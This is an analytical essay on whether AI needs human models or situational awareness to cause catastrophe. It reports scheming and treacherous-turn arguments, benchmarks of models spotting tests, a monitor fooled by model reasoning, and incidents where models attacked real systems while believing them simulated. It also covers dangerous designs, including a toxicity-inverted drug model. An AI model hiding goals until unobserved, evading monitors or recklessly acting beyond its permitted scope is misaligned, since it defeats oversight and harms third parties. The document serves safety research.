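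OpenAI made a mistake like this in 2019 while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings of its text. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people would rate lowest. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that kept the model's text close to ordinary language. OpenAI had told its raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep and only found out when training had finished. The damage was trivial, but the bug could only have this effect because the training signal contained information about what people dislike, whereas a chess program with its reward reversed would just lose at chess.

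This argument supports premise 3 less than it seems to. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that human models make "the very worst outcomes" more likely, but the outcomes that most clearly need a human model are those worse than death, such as deliberate torture. An AI with the goal of solving as many puzzles as possible might still cover the land with data centres and kill people as a side effect, an autonomous catastrophe that would require no knowledge of human preferences. Leaving out human models makes some terrible outcomes less likely but may do little to reduce the chance of mass death from a badly specified goal.

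The best-known claim in "Thoughts on Human Models" is that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that an AI that can predict how its operators will react to an output is only a small change away from one that chooses its outputs to get the reaction it wants. One critic gave the example of a data scientist in a police department who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. That model represents something about people, but nobody would worry that it was close to planning the perfect crime.

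Garrabrant has since explained the claim in a way that answers this objection. He thinks a system that models people might slip into manipulating them, but his main concern is that overseers would not be able to tell the difference. He thinks that after perhaps 20 years of serious work, researchers might be able to tell whether a highly intelligent system is thinking about physics or about humans. He has no hope of telling whether a system is modelling its overseers to help them or to manipulate them. The police model is harmless because anyone can read all of its few dozen numbers. With a very large model whose workings nobody understands, a rule against thinking about people would at least give inspectors something definite to look for.

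### What the absence blocks and what it leaves

A system without a model of humans cannot take steps that depend on predicting or changing what someone thinks. To deceive an inspector on purpose, it must represent that the inspector has beliefs and what would change them. To persuade a minister, it has to know what matters to her, and to make a threat that works, it has to know what people fear. To plan what researchers call a treacherous turn, behaving well during a test and badly afterwards, it has to know that a test is going on and that somebody will read the results. A technical-only system can still mislead people by accident, and its errors may be very convincing, but it can't choose them for their effect on the reader.

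Without human models, some steps become harder but not impossible. Kumar and Garrabrant say that a psychological model makes breaking into secure computer systems much easier, because it helps an AI guess which loopholes people have overlooked. But many loopholes are faults in code, which a system can find by studying the code, without knowing that a person wrote it.

A system might also reason about agents in general. Mathematics includes game theory, which studies how rational players respond to each other, so a system trained on mathematics might know a good deal about opponents and nothing about humans. At a discussion with Garrabrant, an audience member suggested that such an AI could attack whoever was running its sandbox without learning what kind of creature it was attacking. Garrabrant agreed that thinking about agents in general is scary, though less so than thinking about humans.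 He was unsure whether any very powerful AI could avoid thinking about agents in general. If it could not, the clear line between physics and people that his proposal depends on would be much harder to draw.

Leaving out human models also does not give a system good goals. Hubinger asks of each proposal whether people would like a model that perfectly pursued its training objective, which he calls outer alignment. He thinks STEM AI probably fails this test. In the limit, he expects the best STEM systems to have convergent instrumental goals that put them at odds with humans. These are intermediate goals that help with almost any final goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. For example, a system can discover that more computing power helps it prove more theorems without modeling the people who are using the computers.

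Hubinger hopes that training will not in practice produce the system that the limit describes, because developers will inspect the model and stop it from ever considering anything outside its sandbox. But he points out that a model that thinks only about its sandbox could still create other models that think about what is outside. If the best way to solve a hard engineering problem is to build and train a new learning system, nothing guarantees that the new system will share the old one's restrictions. He notes that this problem affects all methods of controlling what a model learns to pursue, but is especially serious here. For premise 3, this means that a system's ignorance of people is reliable only if everything it builds is ignorant of them too.

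Hubinger suggests two possible remedies. Developers could try to prevent the model from searching internally for ways to achieve a goal, or they could make sure that any such search is myopic. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard and ignores the consequences of giving it, so it has no reason to create a helper that will act later. Hubinger thinks either condition would be easier to enforce in a system without human models, because modelling an agent, such as a human, makes a model more likely to become agent-like itself. Kumar and Garrabrant also believe in this effect but expect it to be small.

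The absence of human models also doesn't prevent people from building a dangerous design in good faith, or contain anything that spreads by itself after release. Hubinger adds that STEM AI could produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no easier to align.

### Garrabrant and Shah on whether it can be done

In a conversation published in 2021, Garrabrant, who worked at MIRI, discussed these ideas with Rohin Shah, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind. Garrabrant argued that AI without human models might be able to do advanced science, might be significantly easier to align, and might be enough to get humanity safely through the development of advanced AI. He gave the second claim a moderate probability and the third a small one, but thought the combination deserved far more attention than it was getting. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about all three.

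Many plans for safe AI rely on human oversight. In iterated amplification, for instance, a person breaks a hard problem into pieces, an AI helps with the pieces, and the AI then learns to imitate the two of them working together. Garrabrant worried that a system trained this way would absorb information about its overseers even if every problem it solved was about physics.

Shah thought that how much a system models humans depends mostly on its task, not on who gives it feedback. A sales system would have to understand customers however its makers trained it. A physics system could learn from human feedback and still know little about humans.

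During the conversation, Shah came to accept part of Garrabrant's point. Overseers can judge a system by its results alone, such as whether its prediction matched the experiment, or also by how it reached them. Judging only results can leave the system knowing very little about people, but judging its reasoning gives it much more information about them, because there is no human-independent standard for good reasoning. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about humans by ten for a physics system, a figure he said he had made up, but might add only 1% for a sales or marketing system.

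Ten times a very small amount of knowledge about people may still be small. But the increase is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on premise 3, because oversight adds proportionally the most knowledge of people to the systems whose safety depends on not having it. Developers could avoid this by judging only results, but then they would have less influence over how the system thinks. Garrabrant described this as a choice between two kinds of risk. A system that discovers how to reason through long trial and error may think in ways that people find alien and hard to inspect, while a system that learns to reason from people may be impossible to check for manipulation. He did not claim to know which risk was greater, so he wanted research on both.

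They agreed that AI can do some strong science without human models. Shah's example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold is good evidence that some difficult scientific problems don't require knowledge of people. But its problem has an unusually clear measure of success, since researchers can compare its predictions with structures that laboratories have already determined. AlphaFold also does not choose which questions to study, plan a series of experiments or design a factory.

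They disagreed about whether this could extend to scientific reasoning in general. Shah would bet against it. He thought that without human examples, a system would need something like an evolutionary process to discover how to reason, and that learning from people would be so much easier that it would probably be the best approach in most cases. Garrabrant thought developers could build in some principles of good decision-making without copying how humans actually decide, and he doubted that human reasoning was a much better source than the alternatives. He imagined systems learning mathematics through something like self-play, in which game-playing programs improve by playing against copies of themselves, and researchers then turning questions about physics into mathematical ones. He said he did not know how to get from there to a technology such as reliable brain scanning.

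If Shah is right, the technical-only system is a poor model of any general AI scientist that people are likely to build, even though narrow versions of it already exist. It could still be a useful thought experiment about what knowledge a catastrophe requires. But a developer who wanted the safety claimed in premise 3 would have to give up a lot of capability.

### Easier to make safe, or harmless?

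None of these authors claims that a technical-only system would be harmless. Yudkowsky writes in Arbital that a behaviorist genie would still require solving most of the problems of building a safe genie and most of the problem of corrigibility, which means getting an AI to accept correction from its operators. He thinks the restriction might make the remaining work significantly easier. Kumar and Garrabrant say they don't mean their arguments to be decisive. They also recommend research on containing systems that have no human models, measuring their side effects, and stopping them from exploiting badly written objectives. This research would be unnecessary if such systems could not cause harm.

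Shah came closest to accepting premise 3, but only up to a level of capability that he did not specify. For systems somewhat more capable than humans, he mostly agreed that an AI that knew nothing about people could not carry out a treacherous turn. For systems far beyond that, he was more afraid of STEM AI than of AI trained under human oversight. He argued that a very intelligent system with goals would have a reason to learn about the world, including humans, and might learn about them quickly.

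The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted even the more modest claim. In a reply to Yudkowsky on Arbital, he wrote that it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for safety, and that the restriction did not seem to make the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine developers who could more or less control an AI until it started thinking about people. Such an AI would have a "super scary bug", and he expected the underlying fault to cause trouble in some other way. This is a good objection to using ignorance as a substitute for good goals, but it is less persuasive against using ignorance as an extra safeguard, since the fault may do less damage in a system that cannot foresee how its operators will respond.

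An extra safeguard could be valuable, but how much it adds depends on whether it fails independently of the others. Suppose an AI has three safeguards, each of which would stop an accident 60% of the time, and one success is enough. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, if they fail independently, but only 60% if they always fail together. A system that understands its overseers may be able to make the safeguards fail together, for example by persuading one person to switch all three off. A system without a human model would have to get past each safeguard separately or find a technical weakness that they share.

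## Whether a system must know its own situation to do harm

Premise 3 covers steps that depend on knowing about people, such as choosing words for their effect on an inspector, and steps that depend on what a system knows about itself. This self-knowledge, called situational awareness, has three parts: identity (knowing that it is an AI, and perhaps which one), stage (knowing whether people are currently training, testing or using it), and reach (knowing what its outputs can affect). Different harms depend on different parts, and a system can have one part without the others.

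### Identity, stage and reach

A program that runs the gates of a dam may have an excellent model of its reach, predicting how far the river will rise for every gate it opens, yet contain no information about programs, tests or companies. A simple filter can learn to tell exam questions from customers' requests by their wording, which is a crude grasp of stage, without representing itself.

Chatbots show knowledge of their identity but of little else about their situation. They readily state that they are language models and name the company that made them, but those facts don't reveal whether a conversation is a test. Even this knowledge of identity may be shallow. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether training could produce systems that fake good behaviour, Carlsmith considers whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had merely memorised such statements as the right answers to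 certain questions. He is wary of that explanation when a model uses the statements coherently across many situations, since real understanding would look the same.

Carlsmith also distinguishes general information about the world from self-locating information about the system's own place in it. A passenger can know every line and timetable of a railway without knowing which train she is on. This distinction matters for the technical-only system because AI training is itself a technical subject. A system that had studied computer science could know in detail how training corrects a model that misbehaves, yet not know that it is such a model. Whether it could infer this from indirect clues is a separate question.

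### Hiding a goal until it is safe to act

The strongest case for treating situational awareness as a precondition for harm concerns systems that conceal their goals. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) makes this case through a hypothetical company, Magma, which trains a model called Alex on many kinds of task and rewards it according to human ratings. Cotra assumes that this method can produce extremely capable systems, that Magma builds the most powerful one it can, and that its safety work covers only everyday misbehaviour.

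In Cotra's scenario, Alex becomes a creative planner and learns a great deal about its own training, including the psychology of its designers. Human raters make systematic mistakes, so Alex can sometimes earn more reward by deceiving them than by being honest. While people remain in control, its best policy is to look safe at all times and deceive them only when that earns more reward. Later, many copies of Alex run research and industry, human control over the details weakens, and the best policy becomes seizing control. If Magma punishes Alex for a failed early attempt, Cotra expects Alex to become more patient.

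Carlsmith, in his 2023 report, calls a system of this general type a schemer and names three prerequisites. It must be situationally aware. Its goals must extend beyond the episode, the stretch of time whose results can affect its reward. And it must aim for reward because it expects this to bring power later, for itself or for other AIs. Cotra's story and Carlsmith's prerequisites fit together as follows:

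1. Training gives the system a goal that its makers did not intend and that extends beyond the episode.
2. The system knows that people are training or testing it, and that they would alter it or shut it down if it revealed the goal.
3. It concludes that it will achieve more by behaving well for now.
4. Its good behaviour passes the tests, so its makers give it more freedom.
5. It recognises a situation in which people can no longer stop it.
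6. It pursues the goal, and people fail to stop it.

Steps 2 and 5 fail if the system lacks situational awareness. In step 2 the system must know what stage it is in, and in step 5 it must also know its reach. Step 1 requires neither, because a system can acquire a bad goal without knowing anything about itself.

A little algebra shows why the plan depends on telling situations apart. Let p be the system's estimate of the probability that people could stop it if it acted now, and q its estimate of the probability of success if it waits. Suppose that being stopped once ends its chances. Acting now is then better when

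1 − p > q

A system that cannot distinguish a test from an opportunity makes the same estimates, p and q, in both, so it either acts in both or waits in both. If it acts, an early test exposes it, and if it waits, its hidden goal never does any damage. Betrayal after a long period of good behaviour therefore requires estimates that change with the system's situation.

Carlsmith points out that a model may need very little self-locating information to start scheming. It could decide that, whoever it is and whatever the date, it will probably do better to satisfy the training signal now and gain power and information later. If so, a developer gains little at step 2 by hiding the company's name or the location of its servers. But a system that knew nothing more would still be stuck at step 5, because it could not recognise its opportunity to stop hiding.

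A system can also pass its tests and turn dangerous later without hiding anything. Carlsmith imagines a model that developers reward for collecting gold coins in a setting where coins are the only gold objects. It may learn to collect anything gold, and nobody will notice until it meets a gold cupcake. If the model doesn't know when it is being tested, it will grab the cupcake in a test as readily as anywhere else. Carlsmith therefore worries less about models without situational awareness, as long as somebody thinks to run that test. Some conditions are hard to recreate in a test, such as a million copies running at once, and an unaware system could still do harm in them. Testers can close such gaps by adding tests, but each new test may also give an aware system practice in looking safe.

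### How well models recognise tests

Much of the recent measurement concerns whether models can tell testing from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) trace this work to the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. For one of the dataset's seven components of situational awareness, models had to classify short text excerpts as coming from a test or from real use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues built a benchmark for this skill alone from 1,000 transcripts.

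Li and colleagues updated the method for newer models. Their collection holds 746 transcripts, of which 413 come from tests and 333 from real use, such as coding sessions and chats that people had shared publicly. A model reads a transcript and then answers up to five questions about it, for instance whether the exchange mainly benefits someone who needs a task done or someone assessing the model. Each answer counts as 1 for "test" and 0 for "real use", and the average is the transcript's score:

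P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

The researchers then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Across 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest within each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

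Some of the models' apparent skill at recognising tests may be sensitivity to writing style. Which AI had written the replies in a real conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A fixed set of questions that worked well for one model could also understate another's AUROC by up to 0.08.

Another approach is to count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw this in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. These results come from different tests, so the two models' rates cannot be compared directly.

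Li and colleagues regard such remarks as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They treat answers to direct questions as an upper bound, reasoning that a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted. The upper bound holds only if the model answers honestly. A system that wanted to appear unaware could give wrong answers, and Li and colleagues say that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested for this.

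Even a high AUROC may not be enough for a system at step 5. If it mistakes just 1% of tests for safe opportunities and takes 500 independent tests, the chance that it exposes itself at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. This invented example overstates the chance of detection, because real tests resemble one another and a patient system could wait for a sign that nobody would fake. But a system that recognises real use may still not know whether it is safe to act. Carlsmith notes that developers may keep monitoring and retraining a model after release, so a schemer also needs to know whether it can escape correction, and it can learn little about that from a real customer's transcript.

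Awareness well short of this level weakens the evidence that developers rely on. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, and it recommended a deeper investigation of the model's awareness of being tested. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are useful evidence that the model does not behave well only in tests, but weaker evidence that it is not still waiting for a chance it considers safe.

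### Harm from mistaking one's situation

In 2026 several models correctly recognised that they were being tested and behaved worse because of it, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave too well. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Each model was doing an exercise in which it had to find secret information on a fictional company's machine. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet available.

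In Anthropic's first account, the models knew they were taking part in a test but wrongly inferred that everything they could reach was meant to be in scope. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment.

By September Anthropic had changed its assessment, having found a fourth incident, from January, and analysed the first three in much more depth. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. It concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the models were reckless, meaning willing to risk harm to finish a task.

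The three models had taken their surroundings to be different things:

| Model | What its reasoning took the surroundings to be | What happened when signs of reality appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | It continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | An elaborate simulation of the internet | It explained the signs away and continued |
| Internal research model | A sealed replica of the internet, with targets meant for other competitors | It stopped after recognising a real company |

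Early on, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, and that this would be "NOT okay". It then wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the machines showed a date in 2026. A model's training data ends months before anyone uses it, so the correct date can look like an invented future one. The model's actions affected 15 real machines, which Anthropic thinks all belonged to security firms that examine suspicious software.

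Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that the system in the incident was real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly labelled new evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The model could recognise a real system, but the context and the course it had already chosen interfered with that ability.

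Better knowledge did not always change the behaviour either. Anthropic replayed the incident from just before the model committed to the harmful plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the internet might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an unmistakable statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

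These results are evidence against the simple explanation that ignorance caused the harm and knowledge would have prevented it. A model that considers harm possible but unlikely still has to decide how much risk to take. When Anthropic interrupted Mythos 5 and asked for the probability that its target was real, the model answered 5%. When asked why it was proceeding at all, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%. If someone fires a gun they believe is probably unloaded and it turns out to be loaded, they were wrong about the gun, but they also made a bad decision about how sure to be before firing.

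The internal research model responded more to evidence. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was not, and stopped once it recognised a real company's name. That was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the incident from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the replay began with a sentence in the model's own reasoning that the situation was real, the model backed off every time. It also took an explicit option to abandon a broken task without penalty every time, starting from the point where its original target disappeared.

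Opus 4.7 made a different kind of mistake by assuming that it had permission to attack. In its reasoning, it identified the target as a real company, so it understood that its actions had real effects. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It lacked knowledge of an institution's rules, which is strategic knowledge but not situational awareness in a narrow sense.

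These incidents were far from catastrophic. The worst direct loss Anthropic reported in July was access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. The models kept to their assigned task, and a later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious. Still, the incidents show that a system can do unintended damage while misunderstanding its situation, and that the misunderstanding can make damage more likely. In Anthropic's later simulation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

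### Scientific ability without agency

The argument about hidden goals applies only to a system that has both situational awareness and goals to hide. Bengio and colleagues propose building a system without goals. Their Scientist AI would consist of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses the theories to answer questions. Both would work with explicit probabilities. To keep it from acquiring goals, they suggest, among other things, a training objective that does not depend on the system's interactions with the real world.

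The Scientist AI differs sharply from Yudkowsky's genie and from STEM AI, which, if they are safe, are safe because of what they do not know. Bengio and colleagues would let the Scientist AI model agents, including humans, because they think a system can model an agent without being one. It could therefore have a detailed theory of how companies train and test AI systems. In the numbered argument, it would fail at step 1 but might easily meet the knowledge requirement in step 2.

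If a system without awareness turns out to have a bad goal, its ignorance still makes the goal easier to catch. A Scientist AI that develops goals may already have the knowledge it needs to hide them, and Bengio and colleagues devote part of their plan to preventing agency from emerging. But a Scientist AI is more useful, because it can study epidemics, economies and other subjects that involve people.

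Carlsmith thinks avoiding situational awareness is an important path to explore, particularly for work such as coding that may not need it, but he does not want to rely on it. An AI assistant that manages someone's calendar has to know the date, whom it is working for and what its messages will do. He expects such awareness to arise unless developers work to prevent it.

One proposed use of the Scientist AI shows why some knowledge of reach is valuable. Bengio and colleagues suggest it as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the probability is too high. When it is unclear whether the surroundings are real, and a simulated action harms nobody, the estimate is

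P(harm) = P(real) × P(harm if real)

Suppose an action would cause harm 90% of the time if the target were real, and a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm. Using Mythos 5's first answer, a 5% chance that the target is real, the estimated risk is 4.5% and the guardrail blocks the action. Using 1%, the low end of its second answer, the estimated risk is 0.9% and the action goes through. A guardrail that relied on the agent's own account of its situation would therefore repeat the agent's mistake. This happened when Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an automated check that reads models' reasoning after the event. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the reasoning that the environment was simulated. A guardrail needs its own evidence about what the other system's actions can affect.

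### When awareness matters

A system needs situational awareness to cause harms that depend on selective concealment. If it hides a goal during training and testing and reveals it when nobody can stop it, it must be able to tell those situations apart. Premise 3 holds for these harms, although the level of awareness required may be low, and developers would struggle to keep a capable general-purpose system below it.

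A system can do harm without knowing its own situation when the danger lies in its output. If people build its flawed design in good faith, or release something it designed that spreads on its own, the damage does not depend on whether the system knew it was an AI or thought it was being tested. The same applies to a bad goal that testing failed to reveal. Premise 3 therefore does not rule out these routes to harm.

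A system that can act directly is more dangerous when it does not know that its actions are real, if knowing would make it hold back. The internal research model is the clearest case. Awareness does not always lead to restraint, however, and Mythos 5 often continued despite acknowledging that it might be on the real internet. A system with only technical knowledge might not hold back even if it knew its actions were real, since it would not know that a machine can belong to someone. Its developers would have to rely on limiting what it could reach.

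For systems that do have some restraint, developers face a conflict because information about what a system's actions can affect may also reveal whether it is being tested. A plain statement that a machine was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5's original plan, but a scheming system could learn from the same statement that it was no longer in a closed test. A developer could try to avoid this conflict by training a system to treat every action as real, in tests as well as in use. The system would then have the same reason for care everywhere and would learn less about when it was being tested. This would work only if the system kept to that assumption despite evidence that it was in a test, and current models are already fairly good at spotting such evidence.

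## Dangerous designs from purely technical goals

Premise 4 is that nobody and nothing else takes the steps that a technical-only system cannot take. But investors, engineers and licensing officials take such steps every day for products they believe in. The premise therefore has to hold for designs that people build in good faith, and those designs can be dangerous in three ways.

Suppose a city asks an AI system for a cheap, strong footbridge. The paint that protects the steel might also poison the river, a property nobody asked about. The bridge might carry the specified load but shake apart in the wind, because the design exploits a gap in a specification that mentioned only weight. Or the system might plant a flaw by deliberately weakening a joint where inspectors won't look. The first two dangers can arise without the system knowing anything about people, but to weaken the right joint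 it has to know something about who checks the bridge and how.

### The fusion generator

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, a 2020 forum post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines asking GPT-N, a much more capable successor to the language models of the time, to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works, he shares it online, and the world soon has cheap, clean power. He never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. If he had, GPT-N would have told him so. People eventually work it out, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

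Wentworth uses the story to argue against two ideas for making AI safe. The first is to let an AI take only actions that people can undo, but nobody can undo the release of information, and an AI that can't share any information isn't very useful. The second is to build AI as a tool and rely on the operator to use it carefully. That works for a table saw because its dangers are obvious, but powerful AI is most valuable on problems too complicated for people to understand, where the dangers are least obvious.

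GPT-N doesn't deceive anyone in this story, and a system with only technical knowledge could produce the same plans. Such a system would also be less likely to volunteer a warning, since it would not know that people fight wars.

### Objections to the story

One commenter replied that nothing is inherently safe, including tools. The usual argument for tool AI is only that it would not be working against its users, which removes one class of danger. Wentworth replied with the example of an aircraft, possibly the B-52, that had identical, adjacent levers for the flaps and the landing gear. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake when landing, until someone put a rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. In his view, a designer who deals with a danger gambles once, at the start, while one who leaves it to users makes them gamble every time they use the system.

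The commenter found this too strong. Accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people have learned how accidents happen, and they could keep falling with AI's help. If the risk of a disastrous oversight stays at 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth each year, the chance is about 82%, and it barely drops after that because the remaining risks add up to very little. The disagreement is largely about whether the risk would shrink. Aviation became safer because each crash was small enough to learn from, whereas people learn of the generator's danger only when the plans are everywhere.

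Another commenter argued that the story is about dangerous technology in wide use, not about misalignment, because GPT-N gave the user what he asked for and the world could end this way even if researchers had solved alignment. On this view, the remedies would be to keep powerful models private and limit what released ones can do. Someone else pointed out that restricting access would be necessary but not enough, because a small group of careful, well-meaning users could also ask for a generator and forget to ask about bombs.

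The objection about misalignment is right on a point that matters for premise 4. People who set off home-made warheads intend the harm, so their attacks would not be an autonomous catastrophe. A generator that exploded by accident could destroy a town without anyone intending it, but the damage would fall far short of the required scale. A builder would also still need materials, which, as one commenter noted, a finished design does not supply.

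Another comment describes how a language model could leave out the warning without hiding anything. Suppose that 99% of the people able to invent such a generator would notice the danger and keep quiet, while the other 1% would miss it and publish. A model trained to imitate published writing would imitate the 1%.

The suggested remedies require the human models that Kumar and Garrabrant want to leave out. Wentworth concludes that the more complex the problems an AI can handle, the more it needs its own model of what humans want. One commenter suggested a system that helps only when it believes the user understands the consequences of the request. A system with only technical knowledge could not model what humans want or judge what the user understands. It could still answer a standard list of physical questions about every design, such as how much energy the device could release at once,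 but someone would have to think of the right questions in advance.

### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

One real refrigerant design had a dangerous property that nobody asked about. Early refrigerators used poisonous, flammable coolants. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, looked for a replacement and found chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were odourless, non-toxic and highly stable, according to The Mindful Word's *Aerosol can spraying Earth*.

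That stability also made CFCs dangerous, because they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them down and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields life from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize for work on ozone, told the Environment & Society Portal that CFCs went into spray cans and refrigerators "without analysis of the impact of the chlorine".

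Scientists began to worry in 1974, but their calculations predicted much smaller losses than those that followed. In 1985 Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that more than half of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Crutzen (2004), in *The Ozone Hole*, lists five conditions that had to coincide:

1. Temperatures fall below about −80°C, so that icy particles form.
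2. Reactions on the particles turn chlorine from harmless compounds into a form that sunlight can split.
3. Sunlight returns after the polar night and splits it into single atoms.
4. The atoms start a chain of reactions that destroys ozone.
5. A stable polar vortex brings down more reactive chlorine from higher up.

Crutzen is not surprised that nobody predicted the ozone hole. The rate of the chain reaction that destroys ozone grows with the square of the concentration of chlorine monoxide, one of the gases involved. Industry had raised the amount of chlorine in the stratosphere about sixfold, so ozone loss became about 6² = 36 times greater.

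Crutzen thinks we were "extremely lucky" that CFCs did not do much more damage to the ozone layer. In his autobiographical chapter in Crutzen and Brauch's *Paul J. Crutzen* (2016), he explains that bromine, unlike chlorine, does not need cold particles to become active, which makes it almost a hundred times more dangerous to ozone, atom for atom. If industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, or if chlorine had behaved more like bromine, he thinks there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

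This case is stronger evidence against premise 4 than the fusion generator, because nobody had to intend the harm. Midgley presumably knew as much about people as any engineer does, but that knowledge had no bearing on the danger. A technical-only system asked for a stable, non-toxic coolant might have proposed the same compounds, and companies would have sold them. It is uncertain whether the bromine version would have killed a large part of humanity. Crutzen describes the loss of ozone but not the number of deaths, and people might have stopped production once they understood the cause.

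### A circuit that became a radio

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe a design that exploited a gap in its objective. They used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that creates many candidate designs, scores them and makes new ones by recombining and altering the best. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, at 25 kHz. It had ten transistors and none of the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the timing. The program built each candidate on a real circuit board with programmable switches and scored it as follows:

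score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the signal, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples taken over about two milliseconds, and k a constant. The long term in the formula rewards a steady signal close to the target. For signals of 60 Hz or less, the score was just a. The researchers rewarded strength even when the signal was only noise, because otherwise the search did not get started.

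Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits did not oscillate stably but amplified radio waves from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Those signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to score well. Nothing in the process represented people, tests or even radio. The score did not depend on whether a circuit produced a signal or picked it up, so the program kept both kinds.

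Bird and Layzell found the receivers by examining the signals with an oscilloscope instead of relying on the score. Independent measurement is a defence against designs like these, but it can fail. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because the instrument had become part of the circuit. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

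Designs that depend on such accidents are usually fragile. Replacing the transistors in one oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%, a problem that a company trying to manufacture it would soon notice. A gap is more dangerous when it involves a condition that no early test includes, such as twenty years of wear, because the design can then spread widely before it fails.

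### Drug and biological design models

An objective can also reward the wrong thing. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with software that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used to design medicines. The software normally penalised molecules that it predicted would be toxic. For a conference talk about misuse, the researchers reversed the penalty so that the software favoured toxicity. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that it was producing deadly designs in under six hours. *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (Suuberg, 2022) gives the total as 40,000 candidates. Nobody made any of the compounds.

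People reversed the penalty on purpose, so the experiment is evidence about misuse. It also bears on premise 4 because they had to change so little. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the task closely resembled the company's routine work. A model can only steer away from toxic molecules if it can recognise them, and that knowledge is entirely technical. An accidental sign error like the one OpenAI made in 2019 could therefore produce a similar list. The molecules would probably go no further, because a drug company tests its candidates in cells and animals, where these would fail at once.

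von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, dismissed the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons as unreasonable, remarking that the world already has enough of them. That is a reasonable point about attackers, who have little need for thousands of new candidates. It has less bearing on accidents, where what matters is whether a harmful design can pass for a useful one.

Since then, models that design proteins or whole genomes have produced designs that work. In 2025 Brian Hie's group at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used models trained on DNA to write genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The group built and tested about 300 of them, and 16 worked. The models had no information about institutions or their own situation. People chose a harmless target, built the designs and tested them.

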